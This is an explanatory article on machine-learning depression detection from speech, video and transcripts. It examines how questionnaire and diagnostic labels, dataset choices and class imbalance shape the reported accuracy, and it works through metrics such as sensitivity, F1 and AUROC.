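# How reliable is automated depression detection from voice and video? Labels, class imbalance and the cost of errors

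## Depression, its questionnaires and the systems that infer it from voice and face

Automated depression detection uses machine learning to estimate, from a recording of someone speaking, whether they are depressed and sometimes how severely. The recording may be an interview, a passage read aloud or a video blog. The software analyzes the sound of the voice, the movements of the face and head, the words, or a combination of these. Research grew quickly after 2013, when the Audio/Visual Emotion Challenge (AVEC), a recurring competition, began giving research groups shared recordings for comparing their depression systems.

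The World Health Organization estimates that about 332 million people have depression, including 5.7% of adults (quoted in Ishikawa and Duke, 2026, *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*). Identifying them takes time from trained people. Song, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Depression Assessment using Machine Learning*, add that clinicians differ in expertise and that patients may exaggerate or play down their symptoms. Making a recording takes less effort and is easier to repeat. How reliably a machine can infer depression from that recording depends first on what "depressed" means.

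### Diagnosis and screening

In the United States and much of the world, clinicians diagnose major depression by the criteria in the fifth edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-5). The criteria include nine symptoms: depressed mood, loss of interest or pleasure, a marked change in appetite or weight, sleeping too little or too much, agitation or slowing of movement, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt, trouble concentrating or deciding, and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide. A person must have at least five during the same two weeks, most of them nearly every day, and at least one must be depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure. The symptoms must also cause marked distress or impair the person's work, social life or other functioning. The clinician must rule out drugs and medical illness as causes, and also a history of mania,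 which would point to bipolar disorder.

All of this requires an interview, and much of it requires judgement. Screening is quicker and cruder. Many people, most of whom have not asked for help, take a short test to identify those who should have a proper assessment. Someone who screens positive still needs the interview. Research papers use "depression detection" for both diagnosis and screening, so a reader has to check which of the two a given system attempts.

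### The instruments that supply the labels

A classifier learns from recordings that each have a label, the answer it should give. Developers score the finished system against a reference standard, the measurement they treat as the truth. This measurement usually supplies the training labels too.

The most used datasets measure depression with the Patient Health Questionnaire, which people fill in themselves. The nine-item version, the PHQ-9, has one question for each of the nine symptoms of depression. Each is scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day) for the past two weeks, giving a total of up to 27. The PHQ-8 omits the question on thoughts of death or self-harm, for ethical reasons according to *AVEC 2016* (Valstar, Ringeval and colleagues, 2016), so its maximum is 24. Scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression, and 10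 is the usual cutoff for a yes/no label. This cutoff is looser than the rule for a diagnosis, which requires at least one of low mood and loss of interest. The other six PHQ-8 questions can contribute up to 18 points, so a person can reach the cutoff without either symptom.

The Beck Depression Inventory is another self-report form, with 21 groups of statements and a maximum of 63 points. The Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale has ten questions about the past seven days and a maximum of 30 points. It is for women around childbirth, and it leaves out fatigue and appetite because a new baby affects both even when the mother is not depressed.

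A clinician scores the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression after questioning the patient. *Dynamic Multimodal Measurement of Depression Severity Using Deep Autoencoding* (Dibeklioğlu, Hammal and Cohn, 2018) treats scores of 15 or more as moderate to severe depression, 8 to 14 as mild, and 7 or less as remission. The scale measures severity, typically in people who already have the diagnosis. Structured interviews, such as the Mini-International Neuropsychiatric Interview (MINI), come closest to the diagnosis. In these, the interviewer asks fixed questions that follow the diagnostic criteria.

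The instrument used to label the data affects what a system can be said to do. Tao, Esposito and Vinciarelli (2023) argue in *The Androids Corpus* that a system trained on questionnaire labels predicts questionnaire scores, and that only psychiatrists' diagnoses make it possible to study the detection of depression. The accuracy of questionnaire labels needs to be examined separately.

### Why voice and face might carry a signal

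Psychomotor change, meaning agitation or slowing, is one of the nine symptoms and counts towards the diagnosis only if other people can observe it. Slowing affects speech as well as gait, so the person talks more slowly and quietly and pauses longer before answering. Speaking also requires fine coordination of breath, larynx and tongue, which a general slowing would plausibly affect. Song and colleagues collect studies that report a narrower pitch range, more pauses and less precise articulation. Studies also report fewer smiles, less eye contact and less head movement. Findings on negative facial expressions conflict, with some studies reporting more of them in depressed people and others fewer.

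The evidence is better for timing than for pitch. In the recordings of Tao and colleagues, depressed speakers took an average of 52.9 seconds to read a short fable, compared with 47.4 seconds for the others. *Acoustic characteristics of depression in older adults' speech* (2023), a Dutch study, also reports differences in speech rate and pause length, even in low-quality recordings. For average pitch, *The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment* (Cantor-Cutiva, Carrillo-González and colleagues, 2026) pooled the six studies with usable figures and found that depressed speakers' voices were only 1.82 hertz lower, a difference that chance could easily explain. The review rated just one of its 17 studies as methodologically strong. Average pitch is a crude measure that doesn't capture pitch range well, but these results don't support the idea that a depressed voice is simply a lower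 one.

Better recordings also cannot make movement and speech fully reliable signs of depression. The diagnostic rule allows 227 combinations of symptoms, 86 of which include no psychomotor change, so some depressed people may neither move nor speak unusually. Slowing also occurs without depression, for instance in Parkinson's disease, which affects the voice in partly similar ways. Agitation meets the same diagnostic criterion as slowing but has the opposite effect on movement and speech.

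### From a recording to an answer

E-DAIC is a research dataset of interviews between volunteers and an animated on-screen interviewer. The average session lasts about 16 minutes.

The software first cuts the sound into short overlapping windows. Tao and colleagues use 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds, which would give about 96,000 windows for this interview. For each window, a program computes the loudness, the fundamental frequency (the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, heard as pitch) and the probability that the window contains voice, which shows where the pauses are. It also computes twelve mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which describe how the sound energy is spread across frequencies and so, roughly, which speech sound the person is making.

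Learned embeddings are an alternative to such hand-picked measurements. Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues (2019), in *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge*, turned four-second stretches of speech into spectrograms, which are pictures of sound, and passed them through neural networks trained to recognise objects in images. They used the networks' internal activations, up to 4,096 numbers per stretch, to describe the voice. These numbers may capture patterns that nobody thought to measure, but no one can say what any single number stands for, which makes it harder to notice when a model is detecting something other than depression.

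The same group analyzed faces with OpenFace, a free toolkit that locates the face in each video frame. It estimates the strength of 17 action units, the numbered muscle movements that make up facial expressions. Unit 12, for example, raises the corners of the lips in a smile. OpenFace also estimates where the eyes are looking and how the head is turned. Privacy concerns have kept the E-DAIC videos from release, according to *Enhancing Depression Detection via Question-wise Modality Fusion* (2025), so outside developers have to work with derived features like these.

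The system must then combine thousands of brief windows into one answer per person. Tao and colleagues tried two ways on their Italian interviews. The first averaged all the windows and gave the result to a support vector machine, a classifier that here draws a straight boundary between the two groups. It classified 73.3% of the speakers correctly. In the second, a recurrent neural network read the windows in order, in stretches of 128, and the majority verdict across the stretches became the answer for each speaker. This method classified 83.9% correctly. The order of the windows probably carries information, but the comparison does not establish this because the two systems also use different kinds of classifier.

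A system that uses both voice and face must combine them, a step called fusion. It can join the features before classification, or classify each signal separately and average the scores. *D-vlog* (Yoon, Kang and colleagues, 2022) takes an intermediate approach with cross-attention, a neural network layer that weighs each moment of one signal by its relation to the other.

Combining voice and video does not always detect depression better than using one alone. Valstar and colleagues flagged a person as depressed only if both the audio and video classifiers did. On the test set, the audio classifier alone found 89% of the depressed people but cleared only 42% of the others, while the video classifier found 78% and cleared 79%. The combination did no better than video alone because audio flagged everyone whom video flagged. Dibeklioğlu and colleagues tracked the severity of depression in 49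 patients over 21 weeks and found that adding voice to face and head movement improved accuracy only marginally.

The system gives each person a score, often between 0 and 1, which may look like a probability without being one. The developer picks a threshold, and the system classifies everyone above it as depressed. The default is 0.5, but that isn't always the best value. When Ishikawa and Duke had a large language model rate the E-DAIC transcripts from 0 to 1, the thresholds that worked best on the training participants were between 0.13 and 0.17. Other systems predict a PHQ-8 total instead of a yes/no answer.

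### The main datasets

Recordings of people talking about their mental health are hard to share, so researchers rely on a few collections. Ishikawa and Duke cite a 2026 review in which 73 of 131 performance estimates for language-based detection came from the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus (DAIC) or its derivatives. Gratch, Artstein and colleagues introduced DAIC in *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (2014).

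| Dataset | People | Depressed | Language and situation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | 189 | 56 (30%) | English; interview by an animated figure under hidden human control | PHQ-8 |
| E-DAIC | 275 | 86 (31%) | English; same figure, partly running on its own | PHQ-8 |
| AVEC 2013/2014 | 292 | severity scores only | German; tasks at a computer, such as reading aloud | Beck inventory |
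| MODMA (audio part) | 52 | 23 (44%) | Chinese; interview, reading and picture description in a soundproof room | psychiatric diagnosis with MINI |
| CMDC | 78 | 26 (33%) | Chinese; semi-structured interview | patients against healthy controls |
| ANDROIDS | 118 | 64 (54%) | Italian; reading and interview, laptop microphone | psychiatrists' DSM-5 diagnosis |
| D-Vlog | 816 (961 videos) | 555 videos (58%) | English; YouTube video blogs | annotators' judgement |

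DAIC-WOZ is a subset of E-DAIC, so good results on both are not independent. WOZ stands for "Wizard of Oz", after the person in another room who controls the virtual interviewer. In the official E-DAIC test set, the virtual interviewer is fully automated, whereas the training data include both automated and human-controlled interviews. Ringeval and colleagues suspected that this difference made the task harder.

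The word "depressed" covers rather different people from one dataset to the next. In *MODMA dataset*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2020) admitted patients with a diagnosis and a PHQ-9 score of 5 or more, and healthy volunteers with no personal or family history of mental disorder. A diagnosed patient who scores 7 on the PHQ-9 therefore counts as depressed in MODMA, while someone who scores 7 on the PHQ-8 does not count as depressed in DAIC-WOZ. Of the 64 patients in ANDROIDS, only 22 had major depressive disorder, and 15 had bipolar disorder.

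D-Vlog has the least clinical labels. Four students watched the videos and marked speakers as depressed if they talked about current symptoms. Yoon and colleagues had found candidate videos by searching for terms such as "my depression diary" for the depressed group and "haul vlog" (a video showing off purchases) for the comparison group. A classifier could therefore do well by telling the two genres of video apart.

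Nearly all these collections have a much higher proportion of depressed people than the general population does. *Differential Mental Disorder Detection with Psychology-Inspired Multimodal Stimuli* (2026) describes a newer dataset that comes closer, in which 67 of 928 participants (7%) have depression. The dataset also includes groups with anxiety and schizophrenia.

### Counting right and wrong answers

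A yes/no test has four possible outcomes. A true positive is a depressed person whom the system flags, and a false negative is a depressed person whom it misses. A false positive is a person without depression whom the system flags, and a true negative is one whom it does not flag. "Depressed" here means depressed according to the reference standard.

Ishikawa and Duke's best E-DAIC model, which works from transcripts, produced 54 true positives, 32 false negatives, 34 false positives and 155 true negatives. The usual measures follow from such counts:

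- Prevalence is the share of the tested group that is depressed: 86 of 275, or 31%.
- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of depressed people whom the system detects: 54 of 86, or 63%.
- Specificity is the share of people without depression whom it clears: 155 of 189, or 82%.

Moving the threshold changes sensitivity and specificity but not the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which depends only on how the scores rank people. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen depressed person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without depression, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. This model's AUROC was 0.768, while the language model's rating alone reached 0.825. With its threshold near 0.15, that rating found 58 of the 86 depressed participants, four more than the best model, but raised 51 false alarms instead of 34.

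## Checking what the training label measures

A system that predicted the labels in DAIC-WOZ or E-DAIC perfectly would reproduce each person's PHQ-8 result, even when that result was wrong. Most widely used datasets have similar questionnaire labels. *Unveiling the Landscape of Clinical Depression Assessment* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2025) compared nine datasets recorded under controlled conditions, five of which had only questionnaire labels.

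The published accuracy of such a system therefore measures how well it agrees with a questionnaire. To estimate how well it agrees with a diagnosis, which is what a clinic wants to know, the clinic also needs to know how often the questionnaire is wrong.

### How often the questionnaire agrees with an interview

The best evidence comes from Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*. They reanalyzed the individual records of 44,503 people from 100 studies, so no study's results were limited to the cutoff that looked best. Everyone had completed the PHQ-9 within two weeks of a diagnostic interview, and 10% had major depression. The researchers excluded people from psychiatric settings and people recruited because of known symptoms, since screening is meant to find unrecognized cases.

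At the usual cutoff of 10, the results depended on the type of interview:

| Interview used as the reference standard | Studies | Sensitivity of the PHQ-9 | Specificity of the PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semistructured | 47 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| MINI | 33 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Other fully structured | 20 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, describe a semistructured interview as a guided diagnostic conversation in which the interviewer can add questions and use clinical judgement. In a fully structured interview, the interviewer reads a script. The first row, for semistructured interviews, is the one to use here because they come closest to ordinary diagnosis. Fully structured interviews produce a substantial number of false diagnoses, according to Negeri and colleagues. Some of the PHQ-9's apparent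 misses in the lower rows are therefore probably people who were wrongly diagnosed with depression in the interview.

The figure of 0.85 is an average over studies that differed considerably. An earlier version of the same analysis, with 17,357 people, put sensitivity at 0.88. Specificity was higher, at 0.89, among people with no existing diagnosis or treatment. These values can also be used for the PHQ-8, because Wu, Levis and colleagues (2020), in *Equivalency of the diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-8 and PHQ-9*, found that it gives similar totals to the PHQ-9 and similar specificity, with at most a minimal loss of sensitivity.

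These error rates would produce many wrong labels in a dataset. In DAIC-WOZ, 56 of 189 people are labelled depressed. If the PHQ-8 was 85% sensitive and 85% specific in that group, only about 40 of the 189 had major depression. The form would have correctly identified 34 of them, missed 6 and wrongly labelled 22 others as depressed. An interviewer would therefore reject the label on about two in five of the "depressed" recordings. The true number could be higher or lower, since the DAIC volunteers were not a typical screening population. Some of the 22 may have had milder depression or another disorder.

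### How the two sets of errors combine

Write q for the questionnaire and c for the classifier, with the classifier's sensitivity and specificity measured against the questionnaire. The classifier can flag a person with major depression in two ways. Either the questionnaire was right about that person and the classifier agrees with it, or the questionnaire missed the person and the classifier disagrees with it. If the two kinds of error are independent, the probabilities multiply and add:

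Sensitivity against diagnosis = Se(q) × Se(c) + (1 − Se(q)) × (1 − Sp(c))

The same reasoning for people without depression gives:

Specificity against diagnosis = Sp(q) × Sp(c) + (1 − Sp(q)) × (1 − Se(c))

If a classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 against the PHQ-8, and the PHQ-8 has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 against diagnosis, then the classifier's sensitivity against diagnosis is 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.71. Its specificity is the same.

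Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, gives a quick estimate of the loss. A J of zero means no better than guessing. Rearranging the two formulas shows that the classifier's J against diagnosis is the questionnaire's J against diagnosis times the classifier's J against the questionnaire, here 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. A questionnaire with a J of 0.70 therefore lowers the classifier's J by 30%. Ishikawa and Duke's best E-DAIC model, with a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 82% against the PHQ-8, would fall to about 56% and 75% against a semistructured interview.

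Independence is a strong assumption. It requires that, among people with the same questionnaire label, the classifier is no more likely to flag those who really are depressed. Suppose 1,000 people take part, of whom 100 have major depression. The PHQ-8 labels 220 of them depressed (85 correctly) and 780 not depressed (15 of them wrongly). A classifier at 0.80 and 0.80 disagrees with 44 of the first group and 156 of the second. Those counts are all that a normal evaluation reveals, and they are compatible with very different results against diagnosis:

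| Whom the 200 disagreements concern | Sensitivity against diagnosis | Specificity against diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| As far as possible, people whom the questionnaire got wrong | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| People with and without depression alike (independent errors) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Only people whom the questionnaire got right | 0.41 | 0.68 |

Real systems could fall on either side of the middle row. Someone with chronic pain may sleep badly, feel exhausted and reach 10 points without being depressed. If they also speak slowly, the classifier will tend to make the same mistake as the questionnaire, which lowers specificity. Someone else may play down their symptoms on the form but still speak slowly because of depression. If the classifier flags them, the evaluation counts the correct diagnosis as an error.

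The usual evaluation can therefore also make a good detector look poor. A detector that identified major depression perfectly in these 1,000 people would flag 100 of them, including 85 of the 220 labelled depressed by the PHQ-8, so its measured sensitivity would be 39%. Only interviews with at least some of the participants can show which case applies.

### How far clinicians agree with each other

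Diagnostic interviews also produce errors. Before DSM-5 was published, its developers ran field trials at eleven academic centres in the United States and Canada. According to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, two clinicians saw each patient on separate occasions, and each made a diagnosis from an ordinary clinical interview. The developers measured agreement using kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

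In the DSM-5 field trials, kappa for major depressive disorder was 0.28, according to *Regier and Sartorius* on the teaching site Psychology Rocks. If two clinicians each diagnosed depression in 30% of the patients, a kappa this low would mean that the second confirmed only about half of the first one's diagnoses. The editorial *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* called the result "obviously a problem", particularly as the criteria had not changed from the previous edition.

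David Kupfer, who chaired the task force behind the manual, offered some reasons in Psychiatric News (2012). Depression often occurs alongside other conditions that the trials focused on, its symptoms can change over several weeks, and the design required two separate interviews. If a patient improved between interviews, the two diagnoses would count as a disagreement even if both were right. The trials also used unstructured interviews, so trained interviewers following a fixed procedure can probably achieve better agreement than the trials found.

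For comparison, the accuracy that Negeri and colleagues report for the PHQ-9 corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45 against a semistructured interview, if 10% of people are depressed. A clinician's diagnosis from a single unstructured interview may therefore not be a better label than a questionnaire score. This doesn't show that the questionnaire is better than a psychiatrist, because the field trials involved patients at centres that often treated the disorders in question, and depressed patients are harder to tell apart from people with other psychiatric disorders than from the general public.

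### What a cutoff of 10 discards

A yes/no label throws away most of the information in a PHQ-8 total. People who score 9 and 10 get opposite labels, while people who score 10 and 24 get the same one. Training then penalizes the system as much for mistaking a 9 for a 10 as for mistaking a 0 for a 24.

Totals near the cutoff are also unstable. *The WONE Index as a Multidimensional Assessment of Stress Resilience* cites a correlation of 0.89 between PHQ-8 scores from the same people a short time apart. That is high, but if scores in a group have a standard deviation of 6 points, it still implies a typical error of about 2 points. Someone whose scores average 9 over many occasions would then score 10 or more about 40% of the time.

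The cutoff of 10 is not a natural boundary either. With a semistructured interview as the standard, Negeri and colleagues found that a cutoff of 8 would raise sensitivity to 0.92 and lower specificity to 0.74, while a cutoff of 12 would lower sensitivity to 0.75 and raise specificity to 0.90. A cutoff of 10 maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity, but they see no clinical reason to choose a cutoff that way, because the right choice depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

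The total score doesn't show which symptoms a person has. The form has eight questions, and four symptoms nearly every day add up to 12 points, so two people can both score 12 without sharing any symptoms. If one reports low mood, loss of interest, worthlessness and slowing, and the other reports poor sleep, fatigue, appetite change and trouble concentrating, there is little reason to expect them to sound alike.

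The PHQ-8 omits the PHQ-9's question on thoughts of death or self-harm. This has little effect on scores overall, because active thoughts of self-harm are uncommon in the general population, as *Excess Burden of Depression among HIV-Infected Persons Receiving Medical Care* notes. But it can change the label of someone who has such thoughts. If they score 9 on the other questions, they reach 10 on the PHQ-9 but not on the PHQ-8. More importantly, a system trained and tested on PHQ-8 labels has not been shown to detect suicidal thoughts, so a negative result from it is no reassurance that a person doesn't have them.

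Developers can avoid part of this loss by keeping the answers to each question and training the system to predict the total score. They can still apply a cutoff afterwards and report how many errors involve people who scored within a point or two of it.

### One model, two questionnaires

Whether a system appears to work at all can depend on the questionnaire used. In *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*, Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues (2026) recruited 390 women in the United States who were around 22 weeks pregnant, through an online survey panel. The women used their web browsers to record a short sound check, a minute of talking about their pregnancy, two minutes of reading a passage aloud and a minute of talking about something else. In the same session they filled in the PHQ-8 and a nine-question version of the Edinburgh Postnatal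 Depression Scale that leaves out the question on self-harm.

Wiley and colleagues then applied the Depression/Anxiety Model, an open-source voice model from the company Kintsugi, without retraining or adjusting it. It was trained on data from about 863 hours of calls with some 35,000 people. The model could process recordings from 136 of the pregnant women, and the researchers also ran it on the two DAIC datasets.

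| People | Label | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | PHQ-8 of 10 or more | 0.706 | 0.620 to 0.785 |
| E-DAIC | PHQ-8 of 10 or more | 0.708 | 0.627 to 0.789 |
| Pregnant women | PHQ-8 of 10 or more | 0.510 | 0.411 to 0.609 |
| The same pregnant women | modified Edinburgh scale of 10 or more | 0.645 | 0.541 to 0.744 |

The fourth row casts doubt on the conclusion, suggested by the first three, that the model fails in pregnancy. The two results for the pregnant women come from the same recordings and model scores, and only the form differs. The gap between them is 0.135 (confidence interval 0.019 to 0.248). Sex doesn't explain the model's failure against the PHQ-8, since it reached about 0.66 among the women in both DAIC datasets.

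Wiley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to emotional distress, whereas the PHQ-8 also counts poor sleep, fatigue and changes in appetite, which pregnancy causes even without depression. They compared the model's scores with the answers to all 17 questions on the two forms. The four strongest correlations were with questions on the Edinburgh scale: crying (0.26), sadness (0.21), feeling overwhelmed (0.20) and anxiety (0.19). Only the correlation with crying remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

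The explanation is plausible, but the PHQ-8 also asks about low mood, and if the model was picking up sadness, its scores should have risen with the answers to that question too. Instead, the correlations were at or near zero for every PHQ-8 question except the one on fatigue (0.11), which is a bodily symptom. The wording or the answer options may matter as well as the balance of symptoms.

The comparison also needs repeating, because the researchers had not planned it in advance and the lower end of the confidence interval is close to zero. The online form replaced the Edinburgh scale's own answer options with a generic four-point scale, so the usual cutoffs may not apply. By those cutoffs, 73.5% of the women in the main sample screened positive on the Edinburgh scale and 55.8% on the PHQ-8, far more than the typical rate in pregnancy of about 21%. Agreement between the two forms on who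 scored 10 or more was only moderate (kappa 0.41), even though the women filled them in during the same session. Since no one interviewed the women, we can't tell from the study which form was closer to the truth.

The type of speech may have mattered too. The Kintsugi model scored 0.653 against the Edinburgh scale on talk about the pregnancy, 0.597 on the other topic and 0.544 on the read passage. The intervals around these scores overlap widely, and the researchers did not test the differences.

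For their main planned analysis, Wiley and colleagues trained their own model on 375 voice measurements from the main sample of 316 women, combined with data on health and living conditions in each woman's postal area. None of the 16 combinations of speech task and label gave a statistically significant result after correction for multiple testing. On the read passage, the model's AUROC against the PHQ-8 was 0.494, and it flagged 64% of the women who reached the cutoff and 62% of those who did not. The voice part of the model also performed at chance on both DAIC datasets. Because the Kintsugi model did better on recordings of the same women, Wiley and colleagues attribute their poor results more to their features and fitting methods than to a lack of signal in the voice.

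### When the label comes from the recording itself

In some datasets, unlike those discussed so far, the label is based on the recording itself. The D-Vlog annotators used each video and an automatic transcript of it. Yoon and colleagues counted statements such as mentions of suicidal thoughts or of a switch to a new medication as signs of current depression. Speakers who said they had recovered or only described a bad day did not count as depressed.

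The label records what people chose to disclose. A depressed person who films a shopping trip and says nothing about their mood counts as not depressed. Four students each labeled 1,000 of the 4,000 candidate videos, so each video had only one annotator and there is no way to measure how often two would have agreed.

Yoon and colleagues released only measurements of the voice and face, so a model can't look up the words that produced the label. It can still tell the two genres of video apart. The depression videos lasted 640 seconds on average and the others 536. Gimeno-Gómez, Bucur and colleagues (2024), in *Reading Between the Frames*, found that speech also took up a smaller share of the depression videos. They trained the same type of model on three datasets. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged people who are depressed, was 0.78 on D-Vlog, 0.67 on DAIC-WOZ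 and 0.56 on E-DAIC. D-Vlog's higher share of depressed cases raises F1 by itself, which accounts for some of the gap. But home videos with uneven sound and lighting ought to be harder to classify than laboratory interviews, so D-Vlog's higher score is probably also partly due to an easier label.

Developers still test depression detection on D-Vlog, for example in *MDD-Net* (2025). *MOGAM* (2024) uses a different set of YouTube videos, found by hashtag, and distinguishes videos from before and after the uploader's clinical diagnosis. That ties the label to a medical event, though the researchers presumably had to rely on the uploaders' own accounts of their diagnoses.

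Clinical interviews can have the same problem, though less obviously. If a clinician asks about each symptom and the answers determine the score, a model that reads those answers can work out the score. Psychologists call this criterion contamination, meaning that the evidence used to predict the score also helped to produce it. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, measured how much difference it makes.

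In one study, 110 people recruited at a university each had two interviews in one sitting. The first covered their life history, including education, relationships, health and coping. The second asked ten yes/no questions adapted from the MINI, and the depression score was the number of symptoms present. Three large language models then estimated that score, once from the transcript of the diagnostic questions and once from the transcript of the life history.

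The correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.88 to 0.90 when the models used the diagnostic questions and 0.56 to 0.63 when they used the life history. The researchers then compared the models' estimates with the PHQ-9, which the participants had filled in separately. These correlations were 0.50 to 0.54 for the diagnostic questions and 0.49 to 0.55 for the life history. The diagnostic transcript's advantage had disappeared, so it had come entirely from the models recovering the participants' answers to the diagnostic questions.

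The life-history interview did touch on sleep and eating, and problems with either can be symptoms of depression. To check whether this explained the results, Li and colleagues left out one symptom at a time, and the correlations hardly changed. A correlation near 0.57 from ordinary conversation is good, since the PHQ-9 and the diagnostic interview correlate at about the same level (0.58). The figure of 0.90 is evidence that a language model can score a completed interview much as a clinician would, but not that it could recognize depression in someone who had not just answered questions about it.

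The experiment used transcripts, but a voice system could have the same problem if its embeddings preserve some of the words, or if long, halting answers to symptom questions sound different from a quick "no". The problem is less likely with DAIC-WOZ because its labels come from a separate form, although a model could use some of the interviewer's questions as another shortcut.

### Diagnosed patients or cheap questionnaires

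C-MIND, the Chinese dataset that Chen and colleagues introduced, avoids both weaknesses. Between 2022 and 2025 they recruited 86 patients with major depression and 83 healthy volunteers at a hospital. Two senior psychiatrists, each with over ten years of experience, interviewed everyone in person and made the diagnosis using DSM-5 criteria. The recordings come from separate tasks with no questions about symptoms. Participants talked about prompts such as a meaningful event or their favourite food, described pictures, and listed as many fruits or cities as they could.

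With labels of this kind, classifiers did much better on voice recordings than on transcripts. Chen and colleagues tried six classifiers on each type of data and scored them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the depressed and healthy groups. The best score was 94% from audio and 76% from transcripts, with most transcript scores between 50% and 70%. These results support analyzing the voice, but they are uncertain. The test set was a fifth of 169 people, about 34, so classifying one more person correctly or incorrectly moves the score by about three points. The other five classifiers scored between 69% and 88% on the same features that produced the 94%.

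The two groups also differ unusually sharply, with patients speaking at about 137 words a minute and volunteers at about 249. Screening rarely involves such a clear contrast, because it has to distinguish depressed people from those who are tired, anxious, grieving or ill. Patients already in psychiatric care may also take medication that affects their speech, so a classifier could be detecting the treatment. Accurate diagnosis doesn't solve these problems, because they come from the choice of participants. And because the two psychiatrists reached each diagnosis together, we can't tell how often they would have agreed separately.

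The case for questionnaires is mainly practical. Recruiting 169 diagnosed participants took more than two years, whereas a form costs almost nothing and needs no clinician, so researchers can label thousands of recordings and repeat the measurement as symptoms change. The retest correlation of 0.89 shows that people answer consistently over short periods. *Cross-Sectional Reference Data From 29 European Countries* reports that the PHQ-8 measures the same thing across the languages of a large European health survey, which makes it easier to combine data from several countries. Wiley and colleagues point out that screening in pregnancy normally means a single questionnaire at a single visit, so a voice tool meant to support screening would be compared with that form anyway.

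A questionnaire can give consistent results and still repeat the same error. A woman who is exhausted by pregnancy will report fatigue every time she fills in the form, which counts towards her depression score. If the eight questions take a couple of minutes, a system that only imitates the answers needs some other advantage, such as reaching people who would never fill in the form or noticing a change between appointments.

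Training and testing don't have to use the same label. Random errors in the training labels make learning harder, but a large dataset can compensate for many of them. Errors in the test labels distort the reported accuracy, and testing more people with the same kind of label doesn't correct this. A developer with a limited budget can therefore reasonably train on questionnaire totals from many people and pay for semistructured interviews with only the test group. The interview should take place within two weeks of the recording and should not be part of the data that the system analyzes. If the test group also fills in the questionnaire, the developer can count how often the classifier, the questionnaire and the interviewer disagree, and doesn't have to assume that their errors are independent.

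## Reading accuracy, precision, recall and F1 when few people are depressed

Even with perfect labels, the usual scores can mislead when most of the people tested are not depressed. In DAIC-WOZ, 133 of the 189 participants fall below the PHQ-8 cutoff, so a program that calls nobody depressed is correct for 70% of participants. Calling everybody depressed gives a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 0.46. An accuracy of 72% or an F1 of 0.50 on this dataset is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a system detects depression.

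These baselines also differ between parts of the same dataset. *Automatic Depression Detection* (2022) counts 12 depressed people among the 35 in the DAIC-WOZ development set, where calling everybody depressed gives an F1 of 0.51 and calling nobody depressed gives an accuracy of 66%. Some studies also drop faulty recordings, as *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) does with ten sessions. Researchers therefore have to calculate the baseline from the people they tested.

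### The formulas, with one worked example

Ishikawa and Duke's best E-DAIC model can serve as the example for all the formulas. Its neural network takes in a transcript of the participant's words, a few measurements of timing and length, and a large language model's rating of the whole interview. The researchers left out one participant at a time, trained the network on the others and used it to make a prediction for the one left out. Adding audio and video did not consistently improve the results.

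The model produced 54 true positives (TP), 34 false positives (FP), 32 false negatives (FN) and 155 true negatives (TN).

| Measure | Formula | This model | Depends on prevalence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 209/275 = 76% | yes |
| Recall (sensitivity) | TP / (TP + FN) | 54/86 = 63% | no |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 155/189 = 82% | no |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 54/88 = 61% | yes |
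| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.62 | yes |
| Macro-F1 | average of F1 for the depressed and F1 for the others | (0.62 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.72 | yes |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 0.72 | no |
| Youden's J | recall + specificity − 1 | 0.45 | no |
| Average precision | precision at each depressed person's score, averaged over the depressed | 0.59 | yes |

The system's accuracy was 76%. Calling nobody depressed would have been 69% accurate, so the system classified 20 more of the 275 people correctly. For someone the system has flagged, the figure that matters is precision, the share of flagged people who are depressed. Here, 54 of the 88 people flagged were depressed according to the PHQ-8.

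F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A system with a recall of 100% and a precision of 1% has an F1 of 0.02. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so true negatives do not affect it. Replacing TP with TN in the formula gives the F1 for people without depression, which is 310/376, or 0.82.

Balanced accuracy and J contain the same information, since J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. Both trivial programs have a balanced accuracy of 0.5, which corresponds to a J of zero.

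Calculating average precision requires each person's score, not just the four counts. Suppose five people are ranked from highest score to lowest, and the first and third are depressed. Precision is 1 with the threshold at the first person's score, because the only person flagged is depressed, and 0.67 with the threshold at the third person's score, because two of the three people flagged are depressed. Average precision is the mean of these two values, 0.83. Random scores would give an average precision about equal to the prevalence (*Metrics reloaded*, 2022), so the model's 0.59 compares with 0.31 for chance.

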